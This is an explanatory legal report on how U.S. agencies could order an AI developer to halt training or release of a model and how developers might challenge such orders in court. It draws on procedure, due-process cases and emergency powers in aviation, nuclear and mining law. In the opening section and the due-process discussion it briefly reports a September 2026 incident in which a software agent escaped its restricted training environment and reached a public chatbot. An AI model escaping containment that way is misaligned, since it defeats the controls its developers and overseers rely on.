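# Court injunctions and emergency procedure in challenges to AI halt orders

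## What is an AI halt order, and how is one challenged in court?

An AI halt order is a binding government command to stop training, using or offering an artificial intelligence model. The developer (the company that trains the model and receives the order) can ask a court to suspend the order while judges decide whether the government had the power to issue it. In the United States, the developer would probably ask within days. This request matters more than the early steps in a lawsuit usually do, because such a case can take a year or more, and developers replace their leading models faster than that.

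A halt order must be binding, so that the company cannot decide for itself when to resume. In September 2026, OpenAI paused training of its most capable models after a software agent got out of its restricted training environment and reached a public chatbot. The Tom's Hardware article *Florida attorney general asks judge to bar OpenAI from developing new AI* described this pause as OpenAI's own decision, and a company can end a voluntary pause whenever it likes.

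Governments might want to stop a model's training run, its internal use or its public release. A training run is the computation, often lasting weeks or months on many thousands of chips, in which a developer adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its outputs. Internal use means that the developer's own staff use the model, for instance to write code. Public release means that outsiders get the model, either through an app or programming interface that the developer hosts, or as weights that anyone can download. A developer can cut off a hosted model within hours of receiving an order, but nobody can recall published weights, because the copies are on other people's machines.

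### Four forms of halt

A federal agency can order one named developer to stop. An agency in a hurry is likely to use this kind of order because it has only one party to notify and, under some statutes, doesn't have to hold a hearing first. The Commerce Department used one in June 2026 to direct Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to two models, as law professor Alan Rozenshtein recounted in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026).

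What a halt order can stop depends on the statute behind it. Export control law governs what foreign persons may receive, so an order under it can restrict a model's release and the work of foreign employees, but it affects a training run only indirectly, by keeping some of the engineers away from it. Two bills in the U.S. House of Representatives would reach further. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a developer's "development, deployment, or internal use" of a model. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would let the Secretary of Homeland Security cut off access to a system or shut it down after certain incidents, but its list of actions does not mention training.

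An agency can instead adopt a general rule for every developer in a class, such as all those training models with more than a set amount of computing power. If a statute authorized it, a rule could stop training, internal use or release across the whole industry, and no company could complain that the agency had singled it out. However, the procedure for adopting a rule usually takes months.

The Commerce Department has already regulated AI by rule. According to Rozenshtein, the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule briefly put model weights on the export control list, before President Trump rescinded the rule. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reported an interim rule of November 16 aimed at Chinese developers who rent computing power on restricted chips in overseas data centers. Rules like this let a government obstruct training by withholding chips,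 without forbidding the training itself.

A presidential directive may be the weakest form of halt order, because an executive order directs federal agencies and binds a private company only if a statute or the Constitution gives the president power over that company. In 1952 the Supreme Court struck down President Truman's seizure of the steel mills because neither gave him that power. The White House claimed no such power in the most relevant recent directive, Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (June 2026). It invited developers to give the government early access to their most advanced models for up to 30 days before a wider release. *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026), from the law firm Skadden, quotes the order's proviso that nothing in it authorizes a "mandatory governmental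 licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing models. *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI*, from the law firm Fenwick, finds no authority in the order to delay or block a release and no penalty for a developer that declines, though it adds that a "voluntary" request may carry some weight when the government is also a large customer.

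A president who wanted to halt a model would more likely tell an agency to use its own statutory powers. The agency could stop any activity those powers cover, and the developer would then sue over the agency's action.

Finally, a government can ask a judge to impose the halt by injunction. On September 28, 2026, Florida's attorney general asked a state court to bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent approval, among other demands listed in WPTV's *Florida Attorney General seeks emergency order to restrict ChatGPT*. An injunction could in principle stop a training run, internal use or release, if the law the government sues under covers the activity and the court has jurisdiction over the developer. The government has to persuade a judge before anything stops, whereas an agency order stops the developer first and is argued over afterwards.

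### Whether any federal statute reaches a training run

No US federal statute in force at the start of December 2026 appears to give an agency express power to stop a training run. Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026), a law firm's selective list last updated on August 3, has only one entry under enacted legislation, the TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025, which deals with intimate images published without consent. In mid-November, Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reviewed proposals for emergency suspensions, shutdown orders and a pause on advanced development, all of which were bills or lawmakers' plans. Wilkins's *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* (2026) likewise described a permit system for training as something legislators were still trying to pass.

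The FRONTIER Act comes closest to granting an express power, but it has not moved far. LegiScan's bill-tracking page, *US HB9925* (2026), listed it in committee after its introduction on July 23. By December 1, Lau and colleagues were citing a Politico report that Representative Lori Trahan, one of the bill's two authors, was rewriting it and might go ahead without the other. They also noted that a business leaders' group had just asked for government authority to halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models, which suggests that the government does not already have it. Senate negotiators were working on a draft with a power to block unsafe models, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). Any bill lapses if the current Congress does not pass it before its term ends in early January 2027, and its sponsors must then start again.

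Without express authority, an agency that wanted to stop a training run in December 2026 would have to argue that a general statute covers it. The candidates include the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, which lets a president who has declared an emergency over a foreign threat block transactions involving foreign interests. Congress wrote neither law with training runs in mind. Rozenshtein thinks the June directive had a plausible legal basis, but concludes that Congress will have to set standards and a process if the federal government means to switch frontier models on and off.

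### Rules, orders and the Administrative Procedure Act

The Administrative Procedure Act (APA) of 1946 governs how federal agencies act and how courts review their actions. It divides most of what agencies do into rules and orders. A rule sets general policy for the future, such as a limit on the computing power any developer may use without a permit. An order decides a case involving named parties, such as by requiring a particular company to stop training a particular model.

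Before adopting a rule, an agency must normally go through notice and comment, which means publishing a proposal, taking written comments from the public, and responding to the significant ones in the final rule. The APA imposes far fewer requirements on an agency issuing an order, unless another statute requires a formal hearing. An official who wants to act quickly therefore has reason to prefer an order to one company over a rule for the whole industry. Commerce's standard way of doing this is the "is informed" letter, which tells a company that it now needs an export licence for a stated activity. As Rozenshtein explains, the requirement applies immediately, without notice and comment.

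The two categories can be hard to tell apart. The APA's definition of a rule includes agency statements of "particular applicability", so a document addressed to a single company can still be a rule. And if an agency sent five developers identical letters on the same evening, with nothing in them about any one company's conduct, the letters would look much like general policy. A developer's lawyers have an incentive to argue that a halt order is a rule, because if the agency needed public comments and took none, that error is easy to prove.

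The APA also lets a person harmed by an agency sue, usually once the agency's decision is final. It requires courts to set aside action that exceeds the agency's statutory authority, omits a required procedure, or is "arbitrary" or "capricious", which roughly means that the agency failed to reason from the evidence to its decision. However, the Supreme Court does not treat the president as an agency under the APA, so a developer cannot use it to challenge a presidential directive itself. Congress has also exempted some functions from most of the APA, including the export control powers that Rozenshtein thinks Commerce relied on in June. A developer facing an order of that kind needs another legal basis for going to court.

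Filing a lawsuit does not by itself suspend a halt order. The order stays in force until it expires, the agency withdraws it, or a court blocks it.

### From restraining order to final judgment

Courts can step in at several stages, and each stage trades speed against thoroughness.

A temporary restraining order (TRO) is the quickest relief. A judge can grant one within days, occasionally within hours and before the other side has answered, to preserve the status quo until a hearing. In federal court it usually lasts no more than 14 days. In a challenge to a halt order, the parties will disagree about whether the status quo is the run as it stood before the order, as the developer will argue, or the halt itself, as the government will.

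A preliminary injunction requires notice to the other side, and normally both sides submit briefs and sworn statements and the court holds a hearing before ruling. In a challenge to a halt order, the injunction would bar officials from enforcing the order against the developer. The injunction lasts until the court decides the case, unless a judge lifts it sooner.

A stay suspends a decision rather than ordering a person to do something. A court reviewing a halt order can stay it, so that the order has no legal effect while review continues. A higher court can also stay a lower court's ruling. If a trial judge blocks the halt order on Tuesday and an appeals court stays that ruling on Thursday, the developer must stop again. An administrative stay is a brief stay that gives judges time to read the filings before they decide whether to grant a longer one.

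Final judgment ends the case in the trial court. Until then, the judge has only estimated who is likely to win. The judge now upholds the halt order or sets it aside, usually based on the record the agency had when it issued the order. The judge may also send the matter back to the agency, which can sometimes issue a new order with better reasons. The losing side can appeal.

The same steps apply when a government asks a court to order the halt, but the roles are reversed. The government seeks early relief, and the developer asks a higher court for a stay.

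### An order at 5 p.m. on a Friday

Suppose a US developer is 60 days into what it expects to be a 100-day training run. At 5 p.m. on a Friday, a federal agency serves it with an order, addressed to it alone, to stop the run immediately. The hour is realistic, since according to Rozenshtein, Anthropic received the June 2026 letter at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday.

Stopping need not destroy the 60 days of work. Engineers regularly save copies of a partly trained model, called checkpoints, and can usually resume from the latest one. But the developer loses time, because every week of halt delays the end of the run by at least a week. Meanwhile, its chips sit idle or go to other jobs, and its competitors keep working.

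A court ordinarily needs far more than the remaining 40 days to reach final judgment, so the decision on early relief matters to both sides. A developer that fails to get relief may win its case long after the model would have been worth having. If a judge suspends the order for 40 days, the run finishes, and a government that wins later can restrict what the developer does with the model but can no longer prevent its creation.

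That evening the developer's lawyers would have to work through roughly these questions:

1. Does the order bind the company from 5 p.m., or did the agency owe it notice and a hearing first?
2. Is the order really a general rule, and if so, did the agency have a lawful excuse for skipping notice and comment?
3. What did Anthropic do in June 2026, and how did that end?
4. Has Congress given this agency power over training runs, and how clearly must it have done so?
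5. Which court can hear the case, and which parts of the agency's decision may it examine?
6. How soon could a judge suspend the order, and how soon could a higher court put it back?
7. What does the company have to prove, and how much of that proof can it assemble over a weekend?
8. What have judges done with emergency requests in earlier disputes involving AI developers?
9. Would a law written specifically for AI change the procedure or the odds?
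10. If the company wins early relief, when could the run restart, and what could still stop it again?

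## Can an agency make a halt order take effect the same day?

An agency can usually make a halt order bind a single developer as soon as it arrives, provided that a statute gives the agency power over the activity it wants to stop. The APA imposes no waiting period on an order to one company, and in an emergency the Constitution lets the government act first and give the company a hearing afterwards. The difficulty is finding such a statute, because Congress has authorized same-day orders for aircraft, nuclear materials and mines, but not expressly for AI training.

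### How little procedure an order to one company needs

The APA treats issuing an order as adjudication, even if nothing like a trial takes place. Notice and comment therefore doesn't apply, nor does the usual 30-day wait before a new rule takes effect. The exceptions that let agencies skip comments on general rules, covered in the next section, matter only if a court decides that the halt order was really a rule.

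Adjudication can be formal or informal. Formal adjudication looks like a trial, with advance notice of the disputed facts and law, a chance to submit evidence, and proposed findings. Section 554 of the APA, reprinted in Open Casebook's *Adjudication*, applies formal adjudication only where another statute requires a decision "on the record after opportunity for an agency hearing". Most agency decisions don't meet that condition.

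Section 554 also exempts military and foreign affairs functions, and an agency halting a model on national security grounds might invoke that exemption. Courts have narrowed the foreign affairs exemption over the years, according to the law professor Donohue (2026) in *The National Security Administrative State*. The agency would gain little from either exemption, because it needs to be exempt from formal adjudication only if another statute requires a formal hearing.

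Informal adjudication has very few required steps, as the U.S. Supreme Court made clear in *Pension Benefit Guaranty Corp. v. The LTV Corp.* (1990). The federal insurer of private pensions had ordered LTV, a steel company in bankruptcy reorganization, to take back pension plans that the insurer had earlier terminated. An appeals court threw out the order because, in its view, the agency should have told LTV what material it was relying on, given LTV an adequate chance to offer contrary evidence, followed ascertainable standards, and explained how it applied them.

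The Supreme Court reversed. It held that judges can't make an agency follow procedures that have no basis in the APA or the agency's own statute. It also held that section 555 of the APA, which sets minimal requirements for informal adjudication, doesn't include a right to see the agency's evidence and rebut it. Section 555 mostly covers smaller matters, such as letting people bring a lawyer when an agency summons them and requiring the agency to give brief reasons when it denies a written request.

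The case leaves a developer two arguments. LTV had not argued that the Constitution entitled it to more procedure, so the Court did not decide that point. The Court also accepted that an agency must explain its decision well enough for a judge to evaluate the reasons it had at the time. A one-paragraph letter could satisfy section 555 and still fail that test. However, the Court said the normal remedy for an inadequate explanation is to send the matter back to the agency for a better one. That would do little for a developer with 40 days of training left unless a judge also suspended the order in the meantime.

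### Suspending a licence without warning

The APA gives more protection to a company that holds a licence. Section 558(c) normally requires an agency to give the holder written notice of the problem and a chance to correct it before starting proceedings to withdraw, suspend, revoke or annul the licence. The agency can skip both steps if the holder acted wilfully or if "public health, interest, or safety requires otherwise". The second exception is broad enough that an official worried about a dangerous model could easily invoke it, though a court could later review whether the evidence supported the finding.

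The APA also defines a licence broadly, to include permits, certificates, registrations and any "other form of permission". If Congress adopted a permit system for training, like the one some Democrats were considering in late 2026, a training permit would almost certainly count as a licence. The agency could then make a suspension take effect the same day by finding that safety required immediate action, unless the new statute set a different procedure.

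As of December 2026, no federal statute appears to require a US developer to get permission before training a model. The developer therefore has no licence to lose and can't demand the warning and second chance that section 558(c) gives licence holders. The agency can't stop the run by suspending a licence, so it needs a power to prohibit the training directly. Section 558(b) forbids an agency to issue any order "except within jurisdiction delegated to the agency and as authorized by law". The exceptions in section 558(c) don't supply that power, because they only excuse an agency from giving a warning before it uses a power it already has.

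The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses reactors and radioactive materials, reads section 558(c) a little more broadly. Its *Hearings on Challenges to the Immediate Effectiveness of Orders* (2015) describes the section as expressly authorizing orders that take effect at once, but the NRC traces its power to issue orders to section 161 of the Atomic Energy Act. Since 1991 its regulations have also allowed orders to people who hold no licence but whose conduct falls within its jurisdiction. The lack of a licence therefore does not rule out a halt order if the agency's own statute covers the unlicensed person directly.

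Section 558 does not apply to Commerce's "is informed" letter, because the recipient has no existing licence to suspend and, in any case, export controls are exempt from that section by statute.

### Acting first and hearing the company afterwards

The Fifth Amendment forbids the federal government from depriving individuals or corporations of property without due process of law. Courts normally take this to require notice and some kind of hearing before the loss, but they have recognized an exception for emergencies for more than a century.

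In *North American Cold Storage v. Chicago* (1908), city health officials told a warehouse company to hand over 47 barrels of poultry that they considered putrid. The company refused, and the officials blocked its business. The Supreme Court held that a city could seize and destroy rotten food without a prior hearing, because the owner could sue afterwards and the officials would have to prove that the food had been unfit to eat.

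*Ewing v. Mytinger & Casselberry* (1950) extended the principle beyond physical danger. Federal officials had seized shipments of a vitamin supplement because they thought its booklet misled buyers, without claiming that the supplement was harmful. The sellers wanted a hearing before the agency could find probable cause for the seizures. The Supreme Court held that they weren't entitled to one, because they would get a full hearing when the government went to court to condemn the goods. The justices acknowledged that seizures could badly damage a business in the meantime.

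*Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981) is closer to a halt order because it concerned orders to stop work. The surface mining statute let federal inspectors shut down a coal operation immediately. The government ordered the operator to stop activity that created an imminent danger to the public or threatened significant, imminent environmental harm, and it had to hold a public hearing at or near the mine within 30 days. It did not take physical control of the mine, as the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Tennessee pointed out in *Concerned Citizens of Appalachia, Inc. v. Andrus* (1980).

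ELR's *Virginia Surface Mining & Reclamation Ass'n v. Andrus* summarizes an earlier ruling in the *Hodel* litigation, in which a trial court concluded that halting a mine for 30 days without prior notice or a hearing denied due process. The U.S. Supreme Court disagreed. It held that the government may impose a significant loss of property without a prior hearing when it has to act swiftly to protect public health and safety. Operators could ask for temporary relief, and officials had to answer within five days. The Court also said that an inspector's mistake in shutting a mine would not make the whole system unconstitutional.

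After these cases, a developer would struggle to argue that due process always requires a hearing before a halt. It would have a stronger argument that the agency must offer one soon afterwards, because none of the three decisions approved a scheme that made the owner wait indefinitely for a hearing.

### The Friday order under *Mathews v. Eldridge*

Courts generally use the test from *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), a dispute over disability benefits, to decide how much process the Constitution requires and when. They weigh the private interest at stake, the risk of a mistake under the existing procedure (along with the likely value of extra safeguards), and the government's interest, including the burden of providing those safeguards. For the developer served at 5 p.m. on day 60 of a 100-day run, the result depends on what the agency knows and how long the order lasts.

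The strength of the developer's interest depends mostly on how long the halt lasts. A weekend halt delays its work by two or three days, but during a halt of several months it could lose most of the model's commercial value, and perhaps some customers and staff. An order with no end date and no scheduled hearing is therefore much harder to defend than one that expires after a week.

The risk of a mistake depends heavily on the kind of evidence. If the agency is responding to something that has already happened, such as a model under training getting into another company's computers, the victim's and developer's records can show fairly quickly whether it occurred. A forecast that the model will become dangerous in the remaining 40 days is much more likely to be wrong, or at least much harder to check. The developer also holds most of the relevant information, including its test results and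 the logs of the run. A phone call at 3 p.m. might reveal that the agency had the wrong model in mind, or that engineers had already contained the incident. Since a call takes so little effort, a court would want to know why the agency didn't make one. The agency might reply that it couldn't verify the developer's answers in two hours, which would often be true.

The strength of the government's interest depends largely on whether the danger comes from the training itself or from what happens to the model later. The agency can point to the agent that got out of OpenAI's training environment in September 2026 as a real example of trouble that began before any release. But if officials mainly fear the finished model, on day 60 they still have 40 days to hold a hearing, and giving 48 hours' notice would do little harm. The same notice could defeat the order's purpose if given on day 99, or if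 the developer planned to publish its weights on Saturday morning.

A court would probably accept the Friday order without a prior hearing if the agency identified a concrete and present danger and offered to hear the developer within days. It would be more skeptical if the order had no end date, relied on a forecast, and used evidence the agency had held for weeks. Judges do take due process claims from AI companies seriously, and Anthropic has already won an early ruling on one against the government in the supply-chain litigation described in a later section.

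### The grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has one of the broadest emergency powers in US law. Under 49 U.S.C. 46105(c) (*Regulations and orders*), its head needs only to be "of the opinion" that an aviation safety emergency requires immediate action. The FAA may then act "with or without notice" and without regard to the APA's procedural requirements. It must immediately begin a proceeding about the emergency and give it priority when practicable. Because the power covers both regulations and orders, a company can't escape an emergency measure by arguing that the FAA should have issued one instead of the other.

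The FAA invoked this power on March 13, 2019. A Boeing 737 MAX had crashed in Indonesia the previous October, killing 189 people, and another had crashed in Ethiopia on March 10, killing 157. Axios' *FAA grounds Boeing 737 MAX aircraft* (2019) reported that the FAA at first reaffirmed that the aircraft was safe while regulators in dozens of countries grounded it. Europe's regulator, EASA, suspended flights from the evening of March 12 under its *Boeing 737-8 MAX and 737-9 MAX* (2019). Canada followed on March 13. Hours later, at about 2:30 p.m. in Washington, President Trump announced the American grounding, according to the aviation news outlet AIN (2019).

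The FAA stopped the whole fleet after two crashes of nearly new aircraft of the same design less than five months apart, on evidence that was suggestive but not conclusive. Its order, *Operators of Boeing Company Model 737–8 and Boeing Company Model 737–9 Airplanes* (2019), cited new information from the Ethiopian wreckage and refined satellite data on the flight path. Together these indicated "some similarities" between the crashes, which called for more investigation of a possible shared cause. The FAA did not say that it had found the cause, or that it was sure the crashes shared one.

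The order took effect immediately. Aircraft already in the air could finish their flights but not take off again, and the FAA could permit flights without passengers for storage, repair or testing. A halt order on training would need similar exceptions so that engineers could save a checkpoint before shutting down the run.

The order had no expiry date. It lasted for 20 months, until the FAA's *Operators of Boeing Company Model 737-8 and Boeing Company Model 737-9 Airplanes* (2020) rescinded it in November 2020. By then the agency had proposed a permanent set of mandatory repairs, considered public comments on them and adopted them as a binding rule. Airlines had to keep the aircraft on the ground throughout that process.

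Anyone with a substantial interest in the grounding could petition a federal court of appeals within 60 days, but the order set no deadline for the court. Boeing had little reason to file a petition, since it had itself recommended a temporary suspension on March 13 while saying it had full confidence in the aircraft, as Business Jet Traveler reported. The grounding is therefore good evidence of how quickly an agency can act, but weaker evidence of how such an order would hold up against a manufacturer determined to fight it, as an AI developer might well be if it thought the government was wrong about its model.

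### Faster review for certificate holders

Congress gave airlines, pilots and others a much quicker way to contest the FAA's suspension of their own certificates. Under the U.S. Code's *Amendments, modifications, suspensions, and revocations of certificates* (2020), they can appeal to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a separate federal agency, and the appeal ordinarily suspends the FAA's order automatically. The order takes effect at once only if the FAA tells the board that there is an emergency and that safety requires the order to take effect immediately.

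The certificate holder then has 48 hours from receiving the order to ask the board to review the claim of emergency. The board must decide within five days of that request. If it finds no emergency that requires the order to take effect immediately, it suspends the order while the appeal continues. It must decide the appeal itself within 60 days of filing. The FAA's findings of fact don't bind the board. The losing side can take the case to a court of appeals.

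In practice, an NTSB law judge rules on the FAA's declaration of an emergency. Under the regulation, as reproduced by FindLaw, the judge must consider whether suspending the order would be likely to compromise safety, and both sides may submit affidavits. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2010), the losing side can't appeal that ruling to the full board. Congress added this review in April 2000. Before then, as the NTSB's *Practice and procedures* explains, no administrative body could review the FAA's declaration.

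A timetable like this would suit an AI developer fairly well. A developer served with a halt order at 5 p.m. on Friday would have to file by 5 p.m. on Sunday and would get a ruling on the claimed emergency by the following Friday at the latest. The 60-day limit on the full appeal would be less useful, because the model in the example has only 40 days of training left.

### Nuclear and mining orders

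The NRC's procedure is less favorable to the recipient. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Orders*, the commission can make an order effective immediately if it finds that public health, safety or interest requires this, or that the violation was willful. The recipient normally has 20 days to answer and demand a hearing. When it answers or sooner, the recipient can also move to set aside the order's immediate effect by arguing that the order rests on "mere suspicion, unfounded allegations, or error" rather than adequate evidence.

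The recipient must first present affidavits or other evidence. The NRC's staff must respond within five days, and it bears the burden of persuading the presiding officer that the evidence is adequate. The NRC quotes a 2005 decision that defines adequate evidence as reliable, probative and substantial evidence. This need not amount to a preponderance, so the staff doesn't have to show that its account is more likely true than not. The presiding officer should generally decide within 15 days.

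Until then, the presiding officer may not suspend the order for any reason. If the officer rules for the recipient, the ruling goes to the commission, and the order stays in force until the commission decides otherwise. Under this procedure, a developer could win its motion on day 15 and still have to wait for the commission before restarting.

The full hearing can take much longer. In January 2006 the NRC barred David Geisen, a former employee of the Davis-Besse nuclear plant, from the industry for five years, effective immediately. Prosecutors also brought a criminal case against him. The NRC's licensing board did not rule on the order until August 2009, more than three and a half years into the ban.

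Mine inspectors can act faster than either agency because they don't need approval from Washington. Under section 107 of the Mine Act (30 U.S.C. 817), an inspector who finds an imminent danger must order the operator to withdraw people from the affected area. The order must be in writing and describe the danger in detail. It lasts until an inspector finds that the danger has gone, unless the Secretary of Labor, the independent mine safety review commission or a court ends it first. The operator has 30 days to challenge the order before the commission, which must offer a hearing "forthwith".

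The same section bars the commission and the courts from granting temporary relief from such an order. This ban is far stricter than anything in the aviation procedure. It is easier to justify for a mine, where an operator can sometimes remove the danger in hours by fixing a roof or clearing gas. If Congress copied the ban into an AI statute, a developer could get early relief only by persuading a judge that the ban was unconstitutional.

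The word "imminent" limits inspectors, however. The 1969 coal mine statute, as MSHA (the Mine Safety and Health Administration) reproduces it, defines imminent danger as a condition that could reasonably be expected to cause death or serious physical harm before anyone can correct it. In 1991 the review commission threw out an order against a Utah mine over large diesel vehicles whose drivers had serious blind spots. According to Ezel's *FMSHRC Commission decision Docket WEST 90-285-R*, a summary of the decision, the commission required an impending danger, not just a hazard that might cause an accident at some future time. A halt order based on what a model might do months after training would face the same objection under a statute with similar wording.

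| Emergency power | Trigger | Evidence | Duration | Speed of review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FAA emergency order (49 U.S.C. 46105(c)) | FAA head's opinion that an aviation safety emergency requires immediate action | No specific standard in the subsection; the 737 MAX order relied on similarities between two crashes | Until the FAA rescinds or changes it; 20 months for the 737 MAX | 60 days to petition a court of appeals; no fixed deadline for a ruling |
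| FAA emergency action on a certificate (49 U.S.C. 44709) | FAA tells the NTSB that an emergency exists and safety requires immediate effect | Affidavits from both sides; FAA's factual findings don't bind the NTSB | While the appeal is pending, unless the NTSB finds no emergency | 48 hours to request review of the emergency; ruling within 5 days; appeal decided within 60 days |
| NRC immediately effective order (10 CFR 2.202) | Wilful violation, or a need to protect public health, safety or interest | "Adequate evidence", which can be less than a preponderance | Until further order | Staff response in 5 days; ruling generally within 15; no suspension meanwhile |
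| Mine withdrawal order (30 U.S.C. 817) | Inspector finds an imminent danger | Detailed written description of the danger | Until an inspector finds the danger gone, or a higher authority ends the order | 30 days to apply; prompt hearing; no temporary relief |

### Why an agency cannot borrow these powers

Lawyers defending an AI halt order could cite all of these procedures to show that same-day orders are familiar and can satisfy the Constitution, but not as a source of legal authority. The FAA can ground aircraft because Congress authorized it to deal with emergencies in air commerce, and a mine inspector can clear a tunnel because the Mine Act allows it. Neither statute gives anyone authority over a data center, even if the danger seems similar.

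Agencies have needed separate grants of power even within a single field. The Pipeline and Hazardous Materials Safety Administration (PHMSA), the federal pipeline regulator, could already issue corrective action and safety orders. But it needed what it called "new authority" to act quickly against an imminent hazard across a group of pipeline owners and operators, and Congress granted that authority in 2016. For railroads, the U.S. Code's *Emergency authority* lets the Secretary of Transportation impose immediate restrictions when an unsafe condition creates an emergency involving a hazard of death or injury. Congress wrote different emergency powers for aviation, pipelines and railroads even though the same department oversees all three.

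On Friday evening, the developer's lawyers should first look for the statute the agency cites. If the letter describes an emergency but cites no law that covers training, they have a strong argument that the agency lacked the power to issue it. If it cites a general law on trade or national security, the dispute will be over whether that law covers training. The developer would be unwise to keep training in the meantime, because it would risk any penalties under the statute if a court later upheld the order.

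## When can an agency issue a general halt rule without notice and comment?

A federal order to stop every training run in the country that uses more than a set amount of computation would be a general rule, so the agency would normally have to put it through notice and comment first. The APA lets an agency skip that process for good cause. Courts have accepted a good-cause claim when the agency documented a danger that could do serious harm during the comment period. They have usually rejected one when the agency offered little beyond a prediction or its own expertise.

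Good cause only excuses an agency from procedure. The power to stop training has to come from a statute either way.

### The three grounds and the 30-day wait

Section 553(b)(B) of the *Administrative Procedure Act* lets an agency skip notice and comment if it finds that they would be "impracticable, unnecessary, or contrary to the public interest". The agency must include this finding in the rule, with a brief statement of its reasons.

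The "unnecessary" ground for good cause won't help an agency that wants to halt AI training. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Good Cause Exception to Notice and Comment Rulemaking* (2025), courts generally limit that ground to purely mechanical actions and rules that hardly interest the public. A meaningful public objection can defeat it, and developers would quickly object to a halt.

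The agency would therefore rely on the other two grounds, which overlap. Notice and comment is impracticable if it would unavoidably stop an agency from doing its job in time. It is contrary to the public interest if it would itself cause harm, for example by prompting companies to rush into the conduct the agency wants to prevent. Agencies often claim both grounds together, and courts rarely separate them.

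A new rule also normally can't take effect until at least 30 days after publication. Section 553(d)(3) lets an agency waive this delay for good cause, but doesn't list the three grounds for skipping notice and comment. Some courts therefore apply a looser test, weighing the need for immediate action against the time people need to prepare. In *Riverbend Farms v. Madigan* (1992), a federal appeals court found good cause to skip the 30 days but not to skip public comment.

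The Congressional Review Act adds a longer delay, usually 60 days, for major rules, roughly those with an annual economic effect of $100 million or more. A halt on the largest training runs would almost certainly qualify as a major rule. An agency can also waive this delay for good cause. A 30-day delay would postpone the halt to day 90 for the developer on day 60 of a 100-day run, while a 60-day delay would let the run finish. An agency that wants to stop runs already under way needs to avoid all these delays.

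### How often agencies skip comments

Agencies often invoke good cause. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, studied rules issued from 2003 to 2010. The Congressional Research Service reports that, in the GAO study, agencies published about 35% of major rules and 44% of other rules without first proposing them. They cited good cause, sometimes alongside another exception, for 77% of those major rules and 61% of those other rules, which is about 27% of all major rules and 27% of all other rules.

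These figures are old, and they measure how often agencies made the claim, not how often courts would have upheld it. They also include many rules that nobody had much reason to challenge.

In April 2025 President Trump directed agencies to invoke the good cause exception when repealing regulations they considered unlawful. Repealing a rule ordinarily requires notice and comment too, so a later administration that wanted to lift a halt rule quickly might also need good cause. An expiry date in the original rule would avoid that problem.

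### Interim final rules and late comments

An agency that skips comments beforehand usually issues an interim final rule. The rule binds people as soon as it is published, like any other final rule, but the agency invites comments afterwards and typically promises to replace it with a revised version.

Agencies often don't finish the rulemaking process after issuing an interim rule. GAO found that agencies failed to respond to comments on about a third of the major interim rules in its study. A 2020 count by the American Action Forum, a policy institute, found that agencies issued no replacement for 69% of interim rules under President Obama and 82% in President Trump's first term. A halt issued as an interim rule could therefore last for years unless the rule contains an end date.

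An agency that wrongly skipped notice and comment can largely repair the mistake by taking comments afterward and issuing a final rule. In *Little Sisters of the Poor v. Pennsylvania* (2020), the Supreme Court treated a request for comments on an interim rule as equivalent to a request for comments on a proposal. Lower courts had asked whether the agency still had an open mind when it read the comments, but the Supreme Court found no basis for that test in the APA. Once a final rule replaces the interim one, a court may also dismiss a challenge to the missing comment period as moot.

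A developer therefore has to get a court ruling before the agency issues its final rule. A lawful final rule six months later doesn't help a company whose run would have ended in 40 days, because the company would already have lost the run under the interim rule.

### Dangers that courts have accepted

An AI agency would probably start with *Jifry*, a post-September 11 security case. In January 2003, the FAA and the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) adopted rules without taking comments. The rules required the FAA to suspend a pilot's certificate automatically whenever the TSA notified it that the pilot was a security threat. The agencies applied the rules the same day to two Saudi pilots, who sued.

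In *Jifry v. Federal Aviation Administration*, the pilots argued that the FAA had no need to hurry because it could already revoke a certificate immediately. Judge Rogers (2004), writing for the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, answered that the FAA could choose whether to use that power, while the new process was automatic. She accepted the agencies' finding that waiting for comments could delay action against "a possible imminent hazard", given their legitimate concern about more attacks using aircraft.

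The court didn't require evidence that an attack was likely during the comment period, even though the agencies had acted 16 months after September 11. But the TSA had assessed each pilot individually, while a limit on computation would stop developers the agency might know nothing about. Congress had also written the automatic process into a statute by the time of the ruling, so the pilots would have gained nothing by winning on the lack of a comment period.

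Other successful good-cause claims involved harm that agencies could count. The Congressional Research Service describes a case in which the FAA issued safety rules for helicopters in Hawaii after seven fatal accidents in nine months. In *Biden v. Missouri* (2022), the Supreme Court let the Secretary of Health and Human Services issue an emergency rule without comment to limit an expected surge of COVID-19. The rule relied on a forecast, but the disease had already killed hundreds of thousands of Americans. Even so, district courts rejected good cause for two other rules that relied on the pandemic.

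### Claims that courts have rejected

*Mack Trucks* shows how a court examines the grounds when it doesn't believe there is an emergency. In 2001 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) ordered a 95% cut in nitrogen oxide emissions from heavy diesel engines, starting in 2010. Most manufacturers developed technology that met the limit, but Navistar chose a different method that did not. It kept selling its engines by using emission credits, and in October 2011 it told the EPA that the credits would run out in 2012.

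The following January, the EPA issued an interim rule, without comments, that let manufacturers sell noncompliant engines if they paid a penalty of $1,919 per engine. Navistar's competitors sued. Judge Brown (2012), in *Mack Trucks, Inc. v. Environmental Protection Agency*, found that none of the three grounds applied:

- Comments weren't impracticable, because the only emergency was the one facing Navistar's finances, and it had arisen from the company's own choices.
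- They weren't unnecessary, because competitors cared a great deal about the rule. Its limited duration could not by itself justify skipping comments.
- They weren't contrary to the public interest. The EPA had argued that skipping comments posed no risk to the public, but it needed to show that taking comments would harm the public.

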